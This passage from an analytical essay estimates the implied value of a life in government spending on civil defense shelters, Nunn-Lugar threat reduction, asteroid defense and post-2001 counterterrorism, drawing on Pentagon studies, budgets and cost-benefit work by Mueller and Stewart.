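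The $12 per person probably comes from the same $3 billion. If so, it measures the program at American prices and does not show what Soviet leaders gave up to pay for it. Staff could account for much of the difference. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put the full-time staff at over 100,000. Paying 100,000 people an American salary of $20,000 would cost $2 billion a year. The same report says that the Soviet Union consistently devoted more resources to civil defense than the United States did, but that outsiders did not know how well Soviet leaders thought the program would work.

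Switzerland and Finland require many owners of new buildings to include a shelter or contribute to one. Much of the money therefore never passes through the treasury, and public spending per person greatly understates the cost of sheltering most of the population. Finland has about 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Sweden has about 64,000, most of them built during the Cold War, with room for 7 million of its 10.6 million people.

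### The Pentagon counts survivors per dollar

In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general working for the Pentagon's head of research, led a study of how the United States could best limit the damage from a nuclear attack. The study compared shelters with missile interceptors, bomber defenses, submarine hunting, and strikes on Soviet missiles before launch. After seeing early results, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a fuller version with contributions from every armed service and the Office of Civil Defense.

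*Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent 2008) describes a method for dividing money among measures to protect the population. A contractor used census data to draw circles with a five-mile radius, about the lethal radius of a one-megaton bomb, and ranked them by population. The top two were in Manhattan. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would know about every American defense and aim each missile where it would do the most damage. For each measure, they then plotted the surviving population against the money spent. The slope of each curve is the number of additional survivors per extra dollar. The best plan makes these slopes equal, because moving a dollar from one measure to another would then save no one.

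The first version, the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), includes estimates for several shelter programs. It assumes a population of 210 million, with 400 missiles aimed at cities and 5,000 megatons aimed at military targets. The last two columns of the table show what each step adds to the one above it.

| Shelter program | Total cost | Share surviving | Extra survivors | Cost per extra survivor |
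|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | – | – |
| 70 million fallout spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | 17 million | $4 |
| 230 million fallout spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | 29 million | $195 |
| Also blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 58% | 13 million | $825 |
| Also blast shelters in the 100 largest urban areas | $22.4 billion | 60% | 4 million | $1,500 |

The first step is cheap, presumably because it uses space in existing buildings. Returns then diminish quickly. Fallout shelters protect people far from any explosion, who need only thick walls and a few weeks' supplies, while blast shelters have to withstand the pressure of a nearby explosion. The study printed only average costs, such as $0.75 billion per percentage point for the largest program, but the last step alone cost about $3.1 billion per point.

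The final version, the Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), priced 240 million fallout spaces at $5.2 billion, or about $55 billion in today's prices. The federal government would have paid $2.9 billion of this, and states, localities and private owners the rest. Over a wide range of attacks, the shelters would have saved 20 to 30 percent of the population, or 40 to 60 million people, at $87 to $130 per person saved if war came. The analysts therefore funded these shelters before other defenses in nearly every plan. To keep 70 percent of Americans alive against one large Soviet force, for instance, they allotted $5.2 billion to shelters, $12.8 billion to missile defense and about $10 billion to everything else.

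The analysts found blast shelters about as effective as missile interceptors at saving lives. They left shelters out of the plans mainly because interceptors would also protect factories, a choice that the civil defense agency's contractors disputed. The analysts also doubted that people would reach the shelters in time. If only half the population used them instead of 90 percent, another 10 percent of all Americans would die.

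These numbers are estimates from a model of a hypothetical war. A Department of Defense (1963) analysis of the shelter program assumed that 10 percent of people would not use an available shelter and that many others would arrive late or leave early. It left out deaths from fires spreading beyond the blast area, on the assumption that the blast protection in ordinary buildings would offset them. The 1964 study counted people who survived the explosions and radiation but did not model the famine that could follow, a danger that scientists recognized only in the 1980s. If a large share of those 40 to 60 million people would have starved, the cost per survivor would have been correspondingly higher.

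### How the shelter program died

Congress had effectively killed the shelter program six months before Kent's final report, so the report had little to do with the program's failure. In 1963 a House subcommittee held long hearings on the subsidies for new shelters. Most members were skeptical at first, and the chairman, Edward Hébert, seemed to enjoy calling hostile witnesses. But Stewart Pittman, the director of civil defense, answered the criticisms point by point, and Hébert ended up lobbying for the bill. The House passed it in September.

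A different House subcommittee controlled the money, and its chairman, Albert Thomas, said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." He also thought stockpiling medical supplies was wasteful because the country already had corner drugstores. His subcommittee cut that year's request from $346.9 million to $87.8 million and barred the agency from using the money to survey or stock shelters.

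Senator Henry Jackson would not advance the bill without a clear sign that President Johnson wanted it. Pittman asked McNamara to get one. On March 2, 1964, he was still telephoning the White House from outside the hearing room but got no answer. Jackson postponed the bill indefinitely, and Pittman resigned within days. Only weeks earlier, McNamara had told Congress that a shelter program could save more lives "dollar for dollar" than further increases in strategic weapons or defenses. Blanchard suspects his later support was partly tactical. McNamara insisted that shelters come before a missile defense, which he did not want to build, and he knew Congress would not pay for the shelters.

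Kent's results then turned McNamara against limiting damage altogether. They showed an unfavorable cost-exchange ratio, which Kent recalls as about 2 to 1 at 70 percent survival and probably 6 to 1 at 90 percent. The published ratios were lower, 0.8 and 1.7, which Kent attributes to the official exchange rate for the ruble. That explanation is puzzling, because the study says it priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them. McNamara also saw that critics of a plan to save 70 percent of the population would point to 60 million dead. He decided to seek a treaty limiting defenses instead, and the aim of limiting damage disappeared from the Pentagon's main strategy document that year.

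The cost-exchange ratio was a good reason not to race the Soviet Union with interceptors, but a much weaker reason not to build fallout shelters. The shelters would have saved at least 20 percent of the population under very different attacks, so the Soviet Union could not have canceled their benefit by adding a few missiles. They also cost the least per life saved of any part of the plan. McNamara rejected the whole plan, including the shelters, because its total cost and death toll were both unacceptable.

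### The price of a life in a shelter

Suppose a government spends $1 per person a year on civil defense, the chance of war is 1 percent a year, and the program would save 25 percent of the population if war came. Each person's annual risk of death falls by 25 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 400, so the implied value per life is $400. If the program would save only 1 percent of the population, the risk falls by 1 in 10,000 and the implied value is $10,000. These values are in early-1960s dollars and equal about $4,400 and $110,000 today, far below the $13 million per life that regulators use.

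All three inputs are illustrative. The $1 per person is close to what Congress granted in 1961, but the 25 percent applies to the full fallout program, which would have cost about $27 per person. The 1 percent chance of war is also several times higher than recent forecasts for a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people. If the chance were 0.1 percent a year, both values would be ten times higher.

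The price a government pays for safety is only a lower limit on how much it values that safety, so a low price does not show that it thinks little of its citizens' lives. An offer the government turns down is more informative because its price sets an upper limit, provided the government believed the offer.

The United States turned down the full fallout shelter program. If the chance of war was 1 percent a year and the shelters would last ten years, the chance of needing them was almost 10 percent. At those odds, the $5.2 billion program would have saved an expected 4 to 6 million lives, at roughly $10,000 to $14,000 per life in today's prices, excluding upkeep. If saving a life is worth $13 million and the shelters would have saved 50 million people in a war, they were worth building if the chance of war during their lifetime was more than about 1 in 12,000. Americans were poorer in 1964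 and would have paid less for safety, but not a thousand times less, so the shelters would still have been worth building at a 10 percent chance of war.

Anyone who accepted the Pentagon's numbers and still refused the shelters therefore either thought nuclear war almost impossible or valued lives at a small fraction of what regulators do now. But a member of Congress who expected the shelters to save only half a million people, because the rest would burn or starve, would have needed the chance of war to be at least 1 in 120 to justify them. Someone who also thought shelters made war more likely could reasonably have refused them at any price.

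Kennedy called civil defense "insurance for the civilian population" in case of an irrational attack or a miscalculation. Blanchard points out that this argument did not establish how much to spend. Officials used it to justify both the large program of 1961 and the shrinking ones of the 1970s.

### Why the budgets stayed small

The timing of civil defense funding suggests that it depended partly on how likely war seemed. Congress gave Kennedy all the money he requested during the Berlin crisis, then cut the program within a year, after the crisis had passed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some members openly questioned the cuts. But a low estimate of the risk cannot explain why the same legislators paid for thousands of nuclear weapons. Tying funding to the perceived risk also led to poor timing. In 1966 a group that included Pittman and several former Pentagon officials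 warned President Johnson that building shelters during a crisis might be too provocative or too alarming to attempt.

Many legislators did not believe that civil defense would work, and they had some reason for doubt. After the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon in 1953, the agency decided that cities were doomed and replaced its shelter plans with evacuation. The following year, an American test showed that fallout could cover thousands of square miles, so people who fled would need shelter anyway. One plan had them dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper. *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains that intercontinental missiles later left too little time to evacuate after radar had detected an attack. An observer who had watched three plans become obsolete in ten years could reasonably discount the fourth. Hébert's hearings suggest that this disbelief was sincere, since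 good evidence changed the minds of most of the subcommittee, though not Thomas's.

Military leaders preferred deterrence to civil defense, which many officers in the 1950s saw as a Maginot Line, a costly fortification that would encourage passivity. Kennedy told Congress that shelters could not deter an attack and that a strong enough retaliatory force could deter one without them. After 1964 officials increasingly accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side is safest when both are vulnerable. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses was based on this idea, and a serious shelter program would have been hard to reconcile with it.

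The international comparison partly supports this explanation. Switzerland, Sweden and Finland had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and built shelters for most of their people. But the Soviet Union had both a large arsenal and a large civil defense program, so not every government thought a deterrent made shelters pointless. West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own, yet it had few public shelters, perhaps because it relied on its allies' arsenals.

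Fear of provoking the enemy is harder to separate from a preference for deterrence. Opponents of Reagan's plan said it would help make nuclear war seem acceptable and so make it more likely. Hoegh had argued the opposite in 1958, that shelters would strengthen deterrence by convincing the Soviet Union that the United States could survive an attack and strike back. Neither side had much evidence. The American government did not respond to the Soviet program by preparing for an attack, or even by building many shelters of its own, which is some evidence against the idea that shelters are highly provocative. But alarm about Soviet civil defense helped Reagan's supporters argue for more spending.

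Public apathy is at most part of the explanation. In quiet years, few voters rewarded politicians for preparing, but a speech by Kennedy in July 1961 set off a rush for private shelters. The rush disturbed him so much that he avoided the subject in later speeches. During the Cuban missile crisis, people across the country asked local officials where to go. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe 1981), a history commissioned by FEMA, blames indifference among presidents and in Congress more than indifference among the public. It also mentions excessive secrecy about the effects of nuclear weapons, which made it harder for people to judge what shelters could do.

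Civil defense budgets also reflected a dispute over who should pay. The 1950 civil defense law gave the main responsibility to states and localities, and the appropriations committees cited it for years to justify refusing money for shelters. A legislator who thought states and localities should pay might have valued shelters highly and still voted against federal funding. But no city could expect to change the course of a nuclear war, and few built shelters on their own. The federal budget is therefore a poor measure of what Americans would have paid for protection.

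Sweden and Germany let their civil defense programs run down after the Cold War, then began spending more again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sweden's defense plan for 2025 to 2030 includes more than 35 billion kronor for civil defense, or roughly $55 to $60 per person a year. After adjusting for inflation, that is almost five times the amount per person that Kennedy got from Congress in 1961.

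Germany started from a much lower level, with 579 public shelters that had room for about one resident in 175. In March 2025 it amended its constitution so that the government could borrow more for defense, including civil protection. That June Ralph Tiesler, the head of the federal civil protection office, called for €10 billion over four years, about €30 per person a year. Like Kennedy, he wanted to start with existing structures, and aimed to find a million places in tunnels, underground stations, garages and basements.

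This revival fits the view that budgets follow the perceived chance of war. But the war in Ukraine also showed that ordinary basements and metro stations save lives in attacks with conventional missiles and drones. Swedish and German officials therefore have less reason than Thomas had to doubt that shelters work, and their new budgets can't be treated as spending against nuclear war alone.

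## Threat reduction and asteroid defense: small programs against named dangers

Most defense budgets cover several dangers at once, but a few small American programs each target one stated danger. Cooperative Threat Reduction, also called the Nunn-Lugar program, began in 1991 to keep the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union away from thieves, terrorists and new nuclear states. NASA's planetary defense program looks for asteroids that might hit Earth and tests ways of deflecting them. Because little of each program's spending has to be divided among different dangers, the main unknown in its cost per life saved is how much it lowers the risk.

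### Paying to take apart Soviet weapons

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, nobody could be sure who would control the Soviet arsenal. It held about 30,000 nuclear weapons, spread across four republics that would soon be separate countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022). Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that 3,429 of the long-range warheads were outside Russia.

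That November, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend $400 million of its existing budget on helping the Soviet Union and its successors destroy, move and guard their weapons. The Senate approved the plan 86 to 8. Opponents called it foreign aid, and some warned that Moscow would spend the money it saved on new weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* recounts. William Perry, a defense secretary under President Clinton, called it "defense by other means".

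The work started slowly because the United States first had to negotiate an agreement with each country on customs rules and the legal status of American staff. The Pentagon then supplied equipment and contractors. Some early purchases were cheap, such as $3.1 million for armored blankets to protect warheads in transit. The most expensive was a plant at Shchuch'ye in Russia for destroying nerve agent, which took most of the roughly $1 billion the program spent on Russian chemical weapons. Secrecy caused further delays. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometers of fencing for warhead storage sites, but the Russian defense ministry insisted on installing it itself and reportedly made little progress.

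By May 2013 the program had achieved the following, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013):

| Item | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
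| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 |

The yearly sums that Congress authorized for 1992 through 2012 add up to $8.79 billion, or about $420 million a year. (The research service's table labels the same total as ending in 2010.) Related programs at the Energy and State departments brought the total to more than $13 billion.

Russia let the agreement behind the program lapse in June 2013. By then it could pay for the work itself and did not want American contractors in sensitive military sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. In late 2014, Russia stopped accepting help with guarding its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The program shifted to other countries, and by 2016 more than half of its budget went to securing laboratories and detecting disease outbreaks. It received $282.8 million for 2026, and the Department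 of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* requests $221.3 million for 2027. Both sums are lower than the program's funding in any year from 1992 to 2012, even before adjusting for inflation.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has a much larger nonproliferation budget. That budget was $2.37 billion for 2026, and the agency requested $2.39 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The agency plans increases of about 2 percent a year after that, reaching $2.59 billion in 2031, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

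Only about $656 million of the 2027 request is for the two programs that secure and remove nuclear and radioactive material, the work closest to the original aim of Nunn-Lugar. Research, mostly on detecting foreign nuclear activity, would get $819 million, and counterterrorism and emergency response would get $686 million. The request for Global Material Security, the program that guards material and catches smugglers, is 26 percent lower than the year before. The drop may not mean that officials worry less about theft, since the agency is still using extra money it received for 2026. The Pentagon's program and the nuclear agency's account together total $2.6 billion, less than 3 cents for each dollar requested for nuclear weapons.

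### From warheads to probabilities

If the whole $8.79 billion is charged to the 7,616 deactivated warheads, each one cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $2 million in today's prices. One new ground-based interceptor, which might stop one warhead, costs about $487 million by Moric and Kadyshev's estimate. This comparison makes threat reduction look better than it was, because Russia had agreed in arms control treaties to give up many of its missiles and bombers and would have scrapped some of them without American help. Russia also kept enough warheads to destroy the United States, so removing one may hardly change the chance of a nuclear war or the number of people it would kill.

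The program probably did more good by preventing theft and the appearance of new nuclear states. With its help, Kazakhstan became free of nuclear weapons in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. Ukraine had inherited the world's third-largest arsenal. But some people now argue that Russia would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine, so people disagree about whether even this result made war less likely.

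Nobody has found a good way to measure the effect on theft either. The National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012) quotes an earlier review of American help with controlling sensitive items. The reviewers had no good baseline because they did not know how well the existing controls worked, and they could not separate the American contribution from progress that would have happened anyway. The Academy also ruled out anything like a medical trial, because there are too few projects for control groups and political conditions keep changing.

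A break-even figure is still possible. The $13 billion that the three agencies had received by 2012 is roughly $22 billion in today's prices. If a stolen weapon would kill 100,000 Americans, the programs were worth their cost if they lowered the chance of such an attack by about 1.7 percentage points over two decades. Someone who put that chance at 10 percent in 1991 could easily believe that they did, but if it was only 1 percent, preventing theft could not justify the money on its own, even if the programs removed the risk entirely. As with accidental detonations, the clean record so far does little to settle whether the programs were worth their cost.

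The shrinking budget is also a poor guide to what officials believed. Spending on dismantling missiles fell partly because the contractors had finished much of the work, so a cut could reflect success.

### The price of an American life in asteroid defense

The probability of an asteroid impact is much easier to estimate, since astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 meters across or larger, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflection began around 2015 and led to the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), in which NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

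Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones's paper on AI spending, calculates the value of an American life implied by this program. The calculation starts with two annual probabilities from a federal planetary defense plan. An asteroid that could cause civilization to collapse has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of hitting Earth, and a smaller one that could cause mass casualties in one area has a 1 in 20,000 chance. Chevalier multiplies the second probability by 2 percent because the United States covers about 2 percent of Earth's surface. Adding the two gives an annual risk to Americans of 2.4 in a million.

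Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that lowers the probability of disaster by 12 in a million. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defense from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, which Chevalier generously rounds up to $3 billion. With 340 million Americans at risk, the implied value per life is about $0.75 million. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark Chevalier takes from Jones and about 6 percent of $13 million.

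One term in this sum mistakenly counts everyone in the country as killed if an asteroid destroys an American city. The table shows the result without that term.

| | Chevalier's sum | Civilization-ending asteroid only |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk | 2.4 in a million | 1.4 in a million |
| Fall in probability over ten years | 12 in a million | 7.1 in a million |
| Expected American lives saved | about 4,100 | about 2,400 |
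| Implied value per life | about $0.75 million | about $1.2 million |

Adding the smaller asteroid back with a realistic death toll barely changes the result. If it would kill 1 million Americans, halving the risk saves only five more lives in expectation over the decade. The corrected figure of $1.2 million is still less than a tenth of $13 million, so Chevalier's conclusion that spending is low by the standard of the VSL still holds.

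The guess that NASA has halved the risk is a more serious weakness. DART moved an asteroid about 160 meters across. One large enough to threaten civilization would be at least a kilometer across and weigh hundreds of times as much, so the test may have done little to reduce that danger. We can avoid the guess by calculating the value of removing the whole risk. A 1 in 700,000 annual chance of losing 340 million people is an expected loss of about 490 lives a year, or $6.3 billion at $13 million per life. Current spending of $300 million a year therefore breaks even if it removes about 5 percent of the risk. If it removes less, the current program is poor value, though a method that worked on large asteroids could still be worth billions a year.

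Chevalier describes the reduction as permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting a longer period would lower the price per life. Including the cost of continued monitoring would raise it, as would assuming that some Americans survived the collapse of civilization. Counting everyone in the world instead of only Americans lowers the corrected figure to about $50,000 per life.

Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, by Chevalier's generous estimate. European estimates of the VSL are also about half as large, so the two fall short by a similar proportion. Other countries contribute almost nothing, although a large impact would kill their citizens too. Each government benefits from the others' spending, which gives all of them a reason to spend less.

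Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60 percent of American adults put asteroid defense at the top of NASA's priorities and only 9 percent thought the agency should not work on it, so public opposition does not explain the small budget. But people can rank a task highly without wanting to pay much for it. Few could say offhand whether $300 million a year is a lot to spend on a 1 in 700,000 danger. Chevalier suggests that voters may have trouble judging very small probabilities, in which case they would put little pressure on Congress to spend more.

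### Planning for the worst impact

NASA concentrates on asteroids that could destroy a city or a region, because they hit Earth far more often than larger ones. The philosopher Marks (2022) argues in *The Worst Case* that this priority is wrong, because risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. An object 10 kilometers across, like the one that struck Mexico 66 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs, could end the human species.

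Marks's case for acting now is mostly about timing. Astronomers could not detect such an object until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, and it might then reach Earth in less than a year. Engineers would need far longer to build and test a mission to stop it. Nuclear explosives are the only mature technology for this, so Marks wants them ready for launch or already in position. He contrasts the patchy search for asteroids, in which amateurs still make discoveries, with missile-warning radars, which run continuously and have backups.

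Officials have told Marks that they do not worry about an extinction-size impact because its probability in any year is close to zero. He replies that this probability reflects what people know, not what will happen. Astronomers would still call an impact extremely unlikely the day before they discovered an object on a collision course. The estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, would hit Earth rose to 3 percent in February 2025 before further observations ruled out a collision, though its path had not changed. Marks is right, but a government has to set its budget using what it knows at the time. Every other rare disaster could also begin tomorrow, so his point gives no reason to put asteroids ahead of, say, supervolcanoes.

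At one point Marks suggests that some consequences are so bad that their mere possibility justifies a significant response. This is close to worst-case planning, and it sets no upper limit on the budget. But most of his argument is more conventional and relies on a cost-benefit calculation by Jason Matheny. Matheny assumes a 1 in a million chance of an extinction-size impact over the next century, a world population of 10 billion and a defense that costs $20 billion. If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, the defense costs $4,000 per year of life saved, while American health programs commonly accept $100,000. The $4,000 figure implies that the defense would work about half the time.

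Most of the benefit in Matheny's calculation goes to people who are not yet born. The same $20 billion would save an expected 5,000 of the 10 billion people alive, at $4 million each, which still passes a cost-benefit test that values a life at $13 million. But only about 170 of them would be American, at nearly $120 million each, so a US government that counted only its own living citizens would reject the program. Chevalier's price is so much lower mainly because the impact in Chevalier's calculation is over 100 times as likely. That calculation includes asteroids that could bring down civilization without killing everyone, which are much smaller and more common than the object Marks considers.

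Marks also asks whether anyone could seriously object to the defense even if it cost $1 trillion. On Matheny's assumptions, someone could, because the price would rise to $200,000 per year of life, twice the price accepted in the health programs. The defense would then be worth buying only if humanity could otherwise expect to last at least another 2,000 years.

The nuclear devices are a further difficulty. Matheny's figures imply that the defense would lower the annual chance of human extinction by about 1 in 200 million. The superforecasters put the annual chance of extinction through nuclear war at about 1 in 100,000. If keeping nuclear explosives ready for asteroids raised that risk by even one part in 2,000, the added danger would cancel the whole benefit. Marks accepts that the devices are a hazard but doubts that waiting for a safer technology would help, because anything powerful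 enough to push a large asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. That is a fair answer to people who want to wait, but it does not show that the devices would make the world safer now.

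## Counterterrorism after 2001 and budgeting for the worst case

By 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on preventing terrorism at home than it had before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. By comparison, NASA's planetary defense program costs about $300 million a year. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, who studies the reliability of infrastructure, assessed the increase in counterterrorism spending with the ordinary cost-benefit methods that regulators use and found that its costs far exceeded its benefits. The debate that followed helps explain why security agencies seldom estimate the probability of the dangers they guard against.

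### What the extra money had to achieve

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, estimate the total increase over the decade at about $1.1 trillion in 2010 dollars. Of this, $690 billion was direct spending by governments and private firms, and $417 billion was indirect costs, such as the time passengers lose in airport queues. The total excludes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

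For their test they counted only the yearly increase in government spending, $75 billion. They set out the method in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011):

Benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses in the attack × reduction in risk

They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent. These assumptions favored the new spending, since governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first.

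Mueller and Stewart took $100 million as a high estimate of the damage from a small attack, like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010. The new spending would pay for itself only if 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day, would succeed without any precautions, since $75 billion divided by 45 percent of $100 million is 1,667. The paper says the spending would have to stop all 1,667, but by the paper's own formula it would have to stop only 45 percent of them, or 750, since 750 attacks at $100 million each come to $75 billion.

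Three years later, in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) estimated that a Times Square bombing would cost about $500 million. This is similar to the cost of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which closed businesses and kept travelers away while the police hunted the bombers. They also raised the assumed effect of the new spending to 50 percent. The last column of the table shows $75 billion divided by the loss from one attack.

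| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks a year without any precautions | Attacks the new spending must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 | 750 a year |
| Boston or Times Square bombing | $500 million | 300 | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 0.75 | 1 every 2.7 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 | 1 every 13 years |
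| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 | 1 every 67 years |

If saving lives were the only benefit, and each life were valued at $13 million, the $75 billion would have to save about 5,800 people a year to break even, nearly twice as many as died on September 11. Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the following twelve years. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, compare this spending with the budget of the Los Angeles police, $1.3 billion, which breaks even if it saves about 185 lives a year at $7 million each. The city has some 300 homicides a year and about as many road deaths, so the police could plausibly save 185 people.

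Some counterterrorism spending also passes the test. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on this work. If it removes 90 percent of the risk, it breaks even if an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. Hardened cockpit doors also appear to be worth their cost. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, but Mueller and Stewart think they add almost nothing to other precautions. Airport security delays also lead some people to drive instead of fly, and one study Mueller and Stewart cite estimated that this causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

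### Rare attacks, indirect losses and attacks nobody sees

One reply is that most of the expected damage may come from attacks too rare to appear in a short record. Suppose that without any precautions, terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb in New York once every 30 years, which is roughly the rate at which the new spending breaks even. If old and new precautions together remove 95 percent of the risk, the rate falls to once in 600 years, and a given decade has a 98 percent chance of passing without such an attack. But we would also expect a decade without one if no terrorist group had any hope of getting a bomb, so the record since 2001 can't show which view is right.

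Mueller and Stewart answer that people who fear nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it rather than on guarding thousands of buildings against car bombs. This is persuasive. The threat reduction programs in the former Soviet Union cost about $22 billion over two decades, well under a third of what the new counterterrorism measures cost in a single year. But some general spending, especially on intelligence, could also help stop a nuclear plot.

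The $200 billion estimate for September 11 already includes harm beyond the death toll. Lives account for only $20 billion of it, and most of the rest is lost economic output. The estimate leaves out the wars that followed. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the cost of the Iraq war alone at about $3 trillion. If every attack on the scale of September 11 led to such a war, the new spending would break even by preventing one such attack about every 40 years. Mueller and Stewart point out that the United States paid for both the security and the wars. It could also have avoided the Iraq war at no cost by not invading.

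The hardest reply to test is that security measures deter attackers nobody ever hears about. The wars that nuclear weapons deter are impossible to count for the same reason. As indirect evidence against this reply, Mueller and Stewart note that there were few plots in the months just after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place. This evidence is weaker because the United States invaded Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its base, within a month of the attacks. Mueller and Stewart also doubt that guarding one target would stop a determined terrorist from choosing another.

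As for secret successes, police agencies usually publicize the plots they stop. Some officials claimed to have foiled undisclosed plots, but when the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest asked them for examples, even in general terms, they gave none. The authorities may also have convicted some potential terrorists of lesser crimes, such as immigration offenses. But none of those who were released after short sentences appears in the 54 later terrorism cases that Mueller collected.

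Supporters of the spending have offered little evidence of a large hidden benefit, though none of this rules one out. To defend the whole increase, they have to assume either a fairly high chance of nuclear terrorism or several attacks on the scale of September 11 each decade.

### Why security budgets seldom state a probability

Mueller and Stewart searched the published reports of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created after the 2001 attacks, and found only one numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. The reports described the likelihood of an attack only in words like "high" and "imminent". Insurers have to price the risk, and in 2009 their median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies an annual chance of less than 1 in 30,000 that an attack would destroy it. The premium may understate the risk, because the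 federal government had promised to cover part of the insurers' losses.

A legal exemption partly explains this silence. The White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which still governs how agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations, exempts rules on "a military or foreign affairs function", other than procurement rules and rules on trade in non-defense goods. The exemption's effect on budgets is limited because the order covers only regulations. Even the Environmental Protection Agency does not have to show that its own budget passes a cost-benefit test. A regulation forces private firms to spend money without Congress voting on the amount, whereas Congress votes on the military budget every year and can ask any questions it likes about it.

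The exemption also does not explain the behavior of agencies whose rules it does not cover. When the Transportation Security Administration imposed security requirements on railroads, one carrier complained that the agency had considered the consequences of an attack but not its probability. The agency replied that it had not tried to quantify the reduction in risk because "risk is dynamic". Congressional auditors asked DHS for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. DHS agreed that the study would be useful but said it would burden the agency's resources. Economists have developed methods for such studies. Mansfield and Smith, in *Introducing the issues*, describe these methods as adapting ordinary cost-benefit analysis to security rules.

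Military planners leave out probabilities for a more practical reason. They usually choose a war that the country must be able to fight and work out what forces it would need. In the 1990s, for example, the Pentagon planned for two regional wars at nearly the same time. Planners also tend to consider what an enemy could do rather than what it intends, because intentions can change in a week and a new fleet takes many years to build. The 1964 study of shelters and missile defenses similarly priced the protection needed against attacks of a given size.

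Engineers also use scenarios, but they can often attach a probability to them. The levees in New Orleans had to withstand a hurricane of a chosen severity, and engineers can estimate from past storms how often one that severe will occur. Defense planners have no comparable record for estimating how likely their chosen war is.

In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office in the 1960s, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith attacked an older version of this practice, in which the armed services stated what they "required" without considering the price. Enthoven and Smith wanted to know what each additional bomber or division would accomplish. For nuclear forces, they could set the limit at the point where more warheads would destroy little that the existing ones could not. This approach limits a budget without estimating how likely war is. But it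 works only after someone has chosen the goal, and it cannot show whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

Another difficulty is that terrorists respond to defenses. Suppose a group plans to attack one of ten stadiums and considers them equally good targets, so each has a 10 percent chance of being attacked. Guards at one stadium may cut its risk almost to zero, but if the group picks another, the chance of an attack somewhere is still 100 percent. Missile defense has the same problem, since an attacker can add warheads.

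The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, found the department's models for floods and earthquakes close to the state of the art, but none of its methods for terrorism good enough to support decisions. A common formula multiplied the threat, the vulnerability of the target and the consequences of an attack as if they were independent. The review considered this a serious flaw, because terrorists are less likely to attack a well-guarded target. It recommended models in which the probability of an attack changes with the defenses, including models from game theory.

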